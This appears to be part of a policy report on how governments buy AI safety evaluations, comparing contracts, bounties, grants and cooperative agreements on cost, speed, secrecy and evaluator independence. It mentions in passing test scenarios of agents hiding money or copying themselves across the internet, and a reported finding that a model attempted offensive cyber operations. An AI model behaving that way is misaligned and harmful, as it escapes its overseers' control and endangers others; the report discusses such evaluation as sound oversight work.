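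The remaining pressure was on the organiser, Gray Swan. It needs developers to supply models and money for the next contest, so it has a reason to choose scenarios and present results in ways they can accept. An outside body could reduce that pressure by approving the scenarios and the plan for publishing results before the contest starts.

### How a government can lean on an evaluator

A government that dislikes a finding can delay publication, decline to publish or hire a different evaluator next time, so it seldom needs to ask for a false finding.

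British government contracts can give the buyer more control than the evaluator over what becomes public. Crown Commercial Service's standard terms for RM6213, which follow the same model as the terms for AI services, bar a supplier from publicising any part of its contract without written consent. Both sides must keep each other's confidential information secret. The buyer may release it when it reasonably considers this necessary for its public functions, but the supplier has no equivalent right to warn the public.

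Outsiders can also make freedom of information requests. The buyer may consult the supplier about a request, but under the terms the buyer decides what to disclose and how much, and its decision "does not need to be reasonable". That wording applies between the buyer and the supplier and does not override the law on public access.

Another clause lets the buyer end a contract immediately if the supplier or its affiliates embarrass the buyer or "diminish the public trust" in it. The supplier must then pay the buyer's reasonable costs of finding a replacement for the rest of the contract. This is much harsher than the usual 90-day exit, which does not make the supplier pay those costs.

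The clause presumably exists for scandals such as fraud or abuse by a supplier's staff. No department is publicly known to have used it against an AI evaluator, and a court might refuse to apply it to an accurate report. But a small non-profit that wants to reveal that the government ignored a dangerous result would still need to consider how much it might have to pay.

The hope of renewal can influence an evaluator even without a contract clause. The prospect of a contract like the £5 million one that Rethink Priorities' British company won encourages careful work, but it also gives the evaluator an equally good reason not to annoy the client.

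Grants usually let researchers decide what to publish, but researchers may still want to please the funder in the hope of another grant. DSIT's agreement for the Alignment Project also lets the department change or end the work.

### How often funders suppress results

No survey seems to have asked AI evaluators about interference from funders, but public health provides some evidence. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) identified 208 trials of programmes on diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking and drug use, and contacted their authors, who replied for 104 of the trials. The questions covered seven kinds of interference, such as delaying results until after an election or asking for different conclusions.

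Of the 98 authors who answered those questions, 18 (18%) reported at least one kind. The most common kind was a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable, which 9% reported.

| Funder | Authors who reported interference |
|---|---|
| Government agency with other duties, such as a health department | 28% |
| Government agency that only funds research | 19% |
| Industry | 0% |
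| Philanthropy | 0% |

The pattern fits the worry about government contracts, since a department with its own policies has more to lose from an awkward result than a research council does. But the two figures come from nine and five authors, so the difference could easily be chance. The zeros for industry and philanthropy also come from small groups, so they do not show that such funders are harmless.

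The overall rate is also uncertain. It would be 9% if none of the authors who didn't reply had experienced interference, and 59% if all of them had. The survey counted mild as well as serious pressure, which makes the problem look worse, but it covered only published trials, so it missed any trial that a funder had suppressed completely.

McCrabb and colleagues cite earlier surveys with similar figures, though over longer periods. In Australia, 21% of public health researchers reported that a government funder had suppressed their work at least once in five and a half years. Among Canadian federal scientists, 24% said someone had asked them to leave findings out of a report in the previous five years.

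AI evaluators may face more or less pressure than other paid evaluators. Their results can embarrass a government that is courting AI companies, and officials can cite secrecy as a respectable reason to withhold them. But a security agency that wants to know whether a model can hack its networks has little use for a falsely reassuring result, even if it would rather not publish the findings.

### When the buyer changes its mind

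A funder can also affect an evaluator's work without objecting to any finding. In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The US institute changed more sharply. In March 2025, NIST revised its agreement with members of its AI consortium, dropping references to AI safety and fairness and asking for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI. Its new tasks included testing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

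Evaluators of hacking and biological risks benefited from both changes. CAISI began buying biological and chemical tests before it was renamed and awarded the contracts two months afterward. Specialists in discrimination had more reason to worry. The UK institute still announced its Systemic AI Safety grants that April, but the planned larger grants do not seem to have followed. The new mission may be one reason, though there is no public evidence of that.

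A one-year grant protected the recipients better than a standard British contract would have, mainly because officials had little reason to stop small projects that were under way. Neither obliges a government to keep funding the subject afterwards.

In 2026 the US centre's ability to publish became the bigger issue. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the administration removed a new director after four days, and in June it stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The Office of Senator Budd raised the reported ban with two senior White House officials that month in its *CAISI Letter* (2026). By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent leader.

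Former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear politicians could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

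In October, while the centre was publishing none of its own research, its partner Scale published DualChem's main results. A supplier that sold tests to the centre under a contract could do little if the centre didn't publish, since the client decides what to do with its own results. This shows that a partner can sometimes publish when the agency doesn't, but it is only one case, the centre may have approved the release, and the findings did not criticise the government.

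### When secrecy is the point

Governments have good reason to limit what evaluators publish. They commission some tests because the subject matter is dangerous, and an evaluator with an unlimited right to publish could release material useful to terrorists. It could also reveal a developer's trade secrets, and the company might then stop sharing its unreleased models.

Ministers, unlike evaluators, also answer to parliament for what they buy. If a department pays for tests of AI models' hacking ability and the supplier becomes more interested in political bias, the department is entitled to insist on the hacking tests.

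This is a strong argument for keeping questions, answers and methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding the overall result. The statement "Model A passed the government's threshold for help with chemical weapons" doesn't explain how to make them. It could still help a criminal choose a model, so officials may reasonably want to wait until the developer has fixed the problem or restricted access. After that, this reason no longer applies, and avoiding embarrassment is not a security reason to withhold the result.

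### Terms that would protect an evaluator

A fixed delay before publication would deal with most of this conflict. The evaluator could send its draft to the department, which would have 60 days to mark specific dangerous details for removal. The evaluator could then publish the rest, even if the department had not replied or had ended the contract. A security-cleared reviewer from outside the department could settle disputes and extend the delay for a model that was still unsafe.

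British departments could add two special terms to an order without a new law. One would give the evaluator the right to publish, and the other would state that an accurate report never counts as damaging public trust. DSIT's order to Rethink Priorities contains neither term.

McCrabb and colleagues recommend removing clauses that require a funder's approval before publication. That would suit a study of smoking but not a test of an AI model's weapons knowledge. They also propose a public register of government-funded studies that lists the terms of each award, which would work for both. Journalists and legislators would then know that a test took place and what to ask for, even if its contents stayed secret.

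Evaluators should also publish their clients' names, roughly how much of their income each provides, and any developer that owns shares in them. An organisation that gets 3% of its income from OpenAI has a different problem from one that gets 60%. But disclosure only helps if somebody acts on it. It was well known in Gujarat who paid the auditors, but the false reports continued for years.

Outside review is the closest substitute for the re-checks used in Gujarat. A second team could repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests and report to a body other than the department that ordered them. Gujarat used colleges that could never compete for the audits they re-checked. Finding such reviewers would be harder in AI, because the people best qualified to check a biological evaluation probably sell such evaluations themselves.

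An evaluator with several funders risks less income by offending one of them. If it has four equal funders and one leaves, it loses a quarter of its income rather than all of it. Funders also differ in what they cover. The European tender includes discrimination and free speech, which the British institute has dropped. Adding developers as funders would defeat part of the purpose, because the evaluator would be replacing dependence on a government with dependence on the companies it tests.

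Two governments can also test a model together. In July 2026, after the reported ban on publication, CAISI and the UK institute evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Khanna (2026), a letter from a member of Congress to the US commerce secretary, quotes their finding that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The US government probably found it easy to accept a finding about a Chinese company's model, so a joint test of an American model would be better evidence of whether a foreign partner can keep results public.

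## The same evaluation bought through each instrument

Suppose a government agency needs 40 held-out tests of autonomous AI agents, checked and ready to run within six months (183 days). It could use a bounty, a call-off contract, an open tender, a grant or, in the United States, a cooperative agreement. Earlier programmes supply many of the prices and dates. No government has published enough to cost the whole job, so the comparison also needs assumptions. Four of them apply throughout:

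- The clock starts on the day the call opens.
- A test takes 50 hours to build.
- Government evaluators cost £60 an hour and spend 7.5 hours checking each finished test.
- Final checks take two weeks.

### Forty tests in six months

AISI's bounty gave most entrants about 101 days from the first question session to finish, and the slowest 129 days. On that timetable, the agency would have its first usable test around day 115 and its last around day 143. If, as before, half of all designs pass, 60% of finished tests earn the bounty and the average payment is £7,500, the agency needs 134 designs and 67 finished tests to get its 40 usable tests. It pays £300,000 in bounties and £134,000 for computing. If staff spend an hour on each design, checking costs £38,000, which brings the total to £472,000. The total rises to £772,000 if the agency pays £15,000 a test.

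The bigger risk is ending up with too few usable tests. If only 30% of the finished tests were good enough, the agency would have 20. AISI offered to match applicants who wanted to work on similar ideas, which may have helped some of them finish entries they could not have finished alone.

Call-offs vary widely in speed. Between the deadline for bids and the start of work, DSIT needed only 12 days for its contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations, according to Contracts Finder. DSIT (2025) gives dates 37 days apart for another AISI contract. The gap was 52 days for a £440,000 order for private hacking puzzles, listed by Contracts Finder (2024), and 103 days for the Rethink Priorities order, according to DSIT (2025). (The £440,000 notice closely matches the Stotles listing that seemed to describe the Rethink Priorities order, so that listing may belong to the smaller project.)

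If bidding takes three weeks and a 52-day gap follows, work starts on day 73. If five engineers then each spend 30 hours a week building tests and have a first batch ready for checking after four weeks, the first usable test arrives on day 115. All 40 tests take about 93 days to build and are ready on day 180, three days before the deadline. With a 103-day gap, they would be seven weeks late.

The best guide to the price is the Rethink Priorities order, although DSIT's order form gives an estimate of £817,500 and the later award notice gives £545,000. The form describes the initial period as four months plus two more, so both figures fit a price of £136,250 a month. The higher would cover six months and the lower four, but the department has not explained the difference. Assuming a similar team could build the 40 tests in four months, the agency would pay £563,000, including checking.

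An open tender buys the same work under similar terms, so we assume it costs the same, but the work takes much longer to start. Work on the European AI Office's tender began at least 168 days after the call opened, and CAISI placed its first order with SecureBio 178 days after requesting quotations. If work starts on day 168, as in the European case, the first usable test arrives on day 210 and the last on day 275.

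The most favourable official figure for a grant is the Challenge Fund's promise of a decision within 12 weeks of submission, reported in UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund*. If applicants need four weeks to write a proposal and winners start at once, work begins on day 112. University teams may have to recruit, so this estimate allows eight weeks to the first test and six months to the last. The agency gets one usable test on day 182 and the full set on day 309.

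In this example, three teams each receive £200,000 to build 20 tests, and a third of the tests fall below the agency's standard. Checking the tests brings the total cost to £627,000. If one team gives up after an honest effort, the agency has about 27 usable tests and may have no claim for the missing tests.

NIST expects to make awards about 90 business days after it finishes reviewing applications. If writing and review take four weeks each, the cooperative agreement starts on day 182, just before the tests are due. If a government scientist spends one day a week with each of three teams, and only a fifth of the tests fall below standard as a result, the teams need to build 50 tests instead of 60. At the same £10,000 a test, the agreement costs £558,000, including checks and the scientists' time. Supervision costs £35,000 and saves more than £100,000, but the saving depends entirely on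 the assumed improvement in quality.

### Why £817,500 is not the price of 54 tests

At the bounty's top indicative price of £15,000 per test, the £817,500 on the Rethink Priorities order form would pay for 54 tests, and £545,000 would pay for 36. These figures don't show that either instrument was cheaper.

The bounty price covers only winning tests. If 60% of finished tests win, the computing payments would add £3,333 to the cost of each winning test, and £817,500 would buy 44 of them, not counting staff time.

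The contract price includes project management, insurance, weekly meetings and the repair of faulty work, which the bounty left to entrants or to the institute. The products also differ, and a hacking puzzle may take much more or less time to build than a test of whether an agent can copy itself across the internet. There is no public count of the puzzles that Rethink Priorities delivered.

### The instruments side by side

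The days, costs and failure rates below all rest on the assumptions above.

| Instrument | Control and failure | First usable test / all 40 | Finished tests below standard | Intellectual property | Independence from government | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Agency can reject a test but cannot make anyone finish one | Day 115 / 143 | 40%, unpaid | Depends on the published terms | High; entrants can publish unless the terms forbid it | £472,000 |
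| Call-off contract | Agency can reject work, demand repairs and end the order | Day 115 / 180 | 20%, repaired by the supplier | Usually the government's | Low; the agency controls publication | £563,000 |
| Open tender | As for a call-off | Day 210 / 275 | 20%, repaired by the supplier | Usually the government's | Low; the agency controls publication | £563,000 |
| Grant | Recipient owes effort, not a result | Day 182 / 309 | 33%, already paid for | Recipient's | Fairly high; the recipient can usually publish | £627,000 |
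| Cooperative agreement | Agency shares in the work but has no guarantee of a result | Day 252 / 379 | 20%, already paid for | Recipient's, with a government licence | Medium; the recipient can usually publish but works with officials | £558,000 |

Only the bounty and the call-off meet the deadline. The bounty is cheaper and has 40 days to spare, but the call-off is probably the better choice for this task if the department can sign quickly. Its supplier has a legal duty to deliver, and the tests are easier to keep secret because only five engineers know them. The bounty leaves 27 rejected tests and 67 rejected designs with people who no longer have much reason to keep them secret.

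However, the margin is small enough that a few repairs would make the supplier late. A department that usually needs 100 days to sign a call-off should prefer the bounty.

### Two changes to the task

Suppose the agency instead wants to know whether its tests are valid, that is, whether models that score higher on them help criminals more. It can wait two years for an answer. A team might ask people to attempt realistic attacks with and without various models, then compare their success with the models' scores. The team might also find that this comparison doesn't work and try something else.

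The delay before a grant or cooperative agreement starts now matters much less. Publication becomes an advantage, because other researchers can find mistakes in the method. A cooperative agreement is the best choice if the agency has scientists who understand the problem, and a grant is better if it doesn't. The Challenge Fund is close to a grant of this kind. AISI (2025) listed priority areas for the fund but also welcomed proposals outside them. A contract could pay for researchers' time, but officials would have to write a specification for a method nobody has found yet. A bounty is the least suitable, since the agency can't publish winning criteria for an unknown answer.

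If the agency wants to find failures nobody has thought of in a model already on sale, a prize competition is the natural choice, because judges can recognise many failures from a transcript. Many people can start immediately, as in the Gray Swan contest, without first explaining their ideas in a proposal.

A call-off contract with a specialist red team is the second-best option for finding most failures and the best for finding those too dangerous to reveal to the public. The ranking of the remaining instruments depends mainly on how soon work can start, because a new model may replace the one being evaluated within months.

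| Instrument | 40 held-out tests | Research on validity | Search for unknown failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty or prize | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Call-off contract | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Open tender | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Grant | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperative agreement | 5 | 1 | 5 |

These ranks are judgements, and an agency with unusual staff or purchasing rules could reasonably change some of them. The economists Maurer and Scotchmer argue that ways of paying for research can only be compared within a particular creative setting, which is consistent with how much the bounty's rank changes.

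### Wright's model: who knows whether the work will succeed?

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) provides the standard theory behind these choices, comparing patents, prizes and research contracts. Many researchers could try to solve a problem, but each extra attempt adds less to the chance that somebody succeeds. With a research contract, the government pays for attempts and decides how many to buy. If it offers a prize instead, it pays for success, and researchers keep entering until the average entrant expects only to break even.

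The better arrangement depends on what the government and the researchers each know. In an example with invented numbers, a working test is worth £100,000 to the government and each attempt costs £10,000. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success if the task is easy and a 5% chance if it is hard. Researchers know whether the task is easy or hard, but the government thinks the two are equally likely.

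| Arrangement | Attempts if easy | Attempts if hard | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, government uninformed | 2 | 2 | £22,375 |
| Contract, government informed | 3 | 0 | £28,750 |
| Prize of £40,000 | 3 | 0 | £28,750 |
| Prize of £100,000 | 9 | 0 | £4,902 |

Net benefit here means the expected value of a success minus the cost of all attempts. It excludes the prize because the prize only moves money from the government to the winner.

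A government that doesn't know whether the task is easy or hard compromises and buys two attempts, although the easy task warrants three and the hard one none. A £40,000 prize does better because researchers use their own knowledge and don't enter when the task is hard. But if the government offers the full £100,000 value as a prize, nine teams enter when three would be enough, and their costs use up almost all the benefit.

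*Prizes vs Patents*, a later review of this literature, draws the same general lesson.

A bounty has an advantage over a contract when entrants know better than officials whether an idea will work. Engineers may know better for the 40 tests, but AISI's staff build such tests themselves and know nearly as much, so the advantage is smaller. In research on validity, the researchers are also guessing, and nobody can define success well enough to award a bounty. The case for a bounty is strongest in the search for failures, because attackers know tricks that the organisers don't.

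Wright's model also helps explain AISI's two-stage process, in which the institute used its own knowledge to limit the excess entry that a simple prize would have caused.

### When the next contract is a better reward than cash

An institute that has found a good test still needs someone to maintain and extend it. In *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (2020), Che, Iossa and Rey asked whether the person with the original idea should receive a cash prize or an advantage in competing for that later work.

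In their model, an innovator first puts in effort that the buyer cannot observe. More effort makes a valuable idea more likely, and the buyer can see and prove how valuable the result is. Several firms, including the innovator, then compete to carry out the project, and each knows its own costs. No firm will accept an expected loss, and the buyer must at least break even on each project.

If the buyer also knew the firms' costs, it should reward a good idea only with a cash prize and give the work to the cheapest firm. But when costs are private, the winning firm makes some profit anyway, and the buyer can use that profit as a reward by slightly favouring the innovator. This changes the winner only when two firms are almost equally good choices, so the buyer loses very little, while the innovator's expected profit rises meaningfully.

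Che and colleagues work through a case with one rival, where each firm's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range. Their results are below, converted into pounds with costs between zero and £1 million.

| Value of the idea | Highest cost at which the innovator can win, without favour | The same limit under the best rule | Innovator's cost compared with the rival's | Cash prize? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
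| £200,000 | £100,000 | £74,000 | Must be at least 26% lower | No |
| £700,000 | £350,000 | £461,000 | Can be up to 32% higher | No |
| £950,000 | £475,000 | £950,000 | Can be up to twice as high | Yes |

Even when it favours no bidder, the buyer rejects some projects that are worth more than they cost, because doing so keeps prices down. Under the best rule, the buyer makes the later contract harder for the innovator to win after a poor idea and easier after a good one, and pays cash as well only if the idea is exceptional.

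The buyer keeps none of the expected surplus from that exceptional idea, which would be hard to explain to a finance ministry. This result assumes that the buyer can prove an idea's value, which is doubtful for AI tests. Che and colleagues also consider a buyer that can't write value into a contract. That buyer should still favour the innovator whenever it goes ahead and use cash only as a last resort, but it should never penalise the innovator.

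This supports giving whoever wrote a good agent test some advantage in a contract to maintain it. That person probably knows the code well and may be the cheapest one to update it. But a student who wrote one excellent test may be unable to run a team of engineers. Under the model, the idea should be separated from the later work when innovators are bad at that work, so cash is the better reward for such a student.

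Chile and South Korea use a practical version of the policy the model implies by giving the proposer of an innovative project extra points in the later tender. If the proposer would otherwise lose by 69 points to 72, a five-point credit would reverse the result.

### How tightly to specify the work

An agency must also decide how much of the job to define in advance. The best evidence on this comes from the US Air Force, which funds small companies' research through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. In its conventional calls, the Air Force asks for particular products, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open calls, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

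*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the available budget determined the score needed to win. Companies just above and just below that score should be very similar, so a later difference between the two groups is probably an effect of the award.

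Winning an open award raised a company's chance of getting a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these. They seemed to make companies more likely to win further awards from the same programme, although the evidence is weaker. The open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months' work under a conventional award.

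The open calls attracted younger companies and more companies from places such as Silicon Valley, which could have explained the difference. Howell and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. Among 507 companies that had previously applied to a conventional call, winning an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by 15.1 percentage points. Conventional calls with looser descriptions also led to more patents than tightly specified ones.

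The estimates are imprecise, and the main result may partly reflect a requirement that companies with open awards explore their technology's use with a possible Air Force customer. Some of them may have won later contracts because they had met a buyer. Those contracts also did not have to involve the same technology. Venture capital is no better than patents as a measure of a secret test's value.

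The study compares two kinds of call within one programme, so it offers no evidence that a bounty beats a contract. It suggests, though, that an agency ordering 40 agent tests should not describe all 40 itself. The agency could set the software format, the scoring rules, the secrecy terms and a few broad threats, then ask bidders for the scenarios. An outsider may know a way for an agent to hide money or copy itself that no official has considered. The Air Force used the same scoring process for its open calls as for its conventional ones, so an agency can invite open ideas without judging them by vague standards.

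The results also fit the idea that the prospect of a later contract can motivate companies more than cash. Anduril, a defence company founded in 2017, won its first US government contract through an open award in 2019 and had obtained at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Many companies that wouldn't change their plans for $50,000 would do so for a chance at contracts of that size.

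### Combining instruments

A bounty can identify people who write good tests, and a contract can then pay them to keep the tests up to date. Doing both in sequence takes more than six months, because the bounty ends on day 143 and a call-off needs another 73 days before work starts.

The agency could run a bounty and a call-off at the same time, as the British government did in the winter of 2024–25. If it sought 10 tests through the bounty and 30 through the call-off, at the same cost per test, the total would be about £540,000. The five engineers would need only 70 days to build 30 tests, so they would finish around day 157 and have almost four weeks for repairs. The agency would also learn from the bounty whom to invite to bid next time.

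British law limits how directly a department can reward a supplier it already knows. In January 2024, almost a year before the hacking puzzles, DSIT gave Rethink Priorities a contract, without a competition, for sets of evaluation tasks. The justification recorded on Find a Tender is much the same as for Trail of Bits, that only one supplier could do the work. According to Contracts Finder (2024), the price later rose from £155,012 to £232,518, an increase of exactly 50%, which was the usual ceiling at the time for unplanned extra work from the same supplier.

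A department that has just run a successful bounty would find it hard to claim that only one supplier could do the work, because it would have a list of other possible suppliers.

Under the Procurement Act 2023, a department must normally publish a notice before it awards a contract without competition, which gives rivals a chance to object. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) is one of these notices, and covers the next edition of the International AI Safety Report. The Act also lets a department buy repeat services from an existing supplier if it competed the first contract and said in the tender documents that it might do so. A bounty probably doesn't count as that kind of competition. Giving bounty winners automatic extra points might also breach the duty to treat suppliers alike. It would be safer to invite the winners to bid and let them offer their tests as evidence of quality.

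The EU's innovation partnership procedure is designed for this problem. It lets a buyer pay a company to develop something and then buy the result without another competition, but the later purchase must be in proportion to the investment in research. The US Congress has given the Department of Defense a similar power for prototypes. CAISI can't rely on that power because it belongs to the Department of Commerce.

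Hiring a company to run a prize is legally simpler. DSIT's £2.3 million contract for administering its evaluation fund may have worked this way. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) is a clearer example. It sought a partner that would be obliged to build and maintain an online arena for testing the security of AI agents. Anyone in the world can enter the arena's challenges, using whatever approach they like, and compete for a prize pool of several million pounds. ARIA will also use the arena to test research it has funded.

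A grant can also come before a contract. If a university team with a grant found a reliable way to check whether agent tests predict real harm, a department could hire a company to apply that method to the department's existing tests. The department would first need the right to use the method. If the team also wanted to bid for the contract, the department would have to give the other bidders the same information, or they could complain that the team had an unfair advantage.
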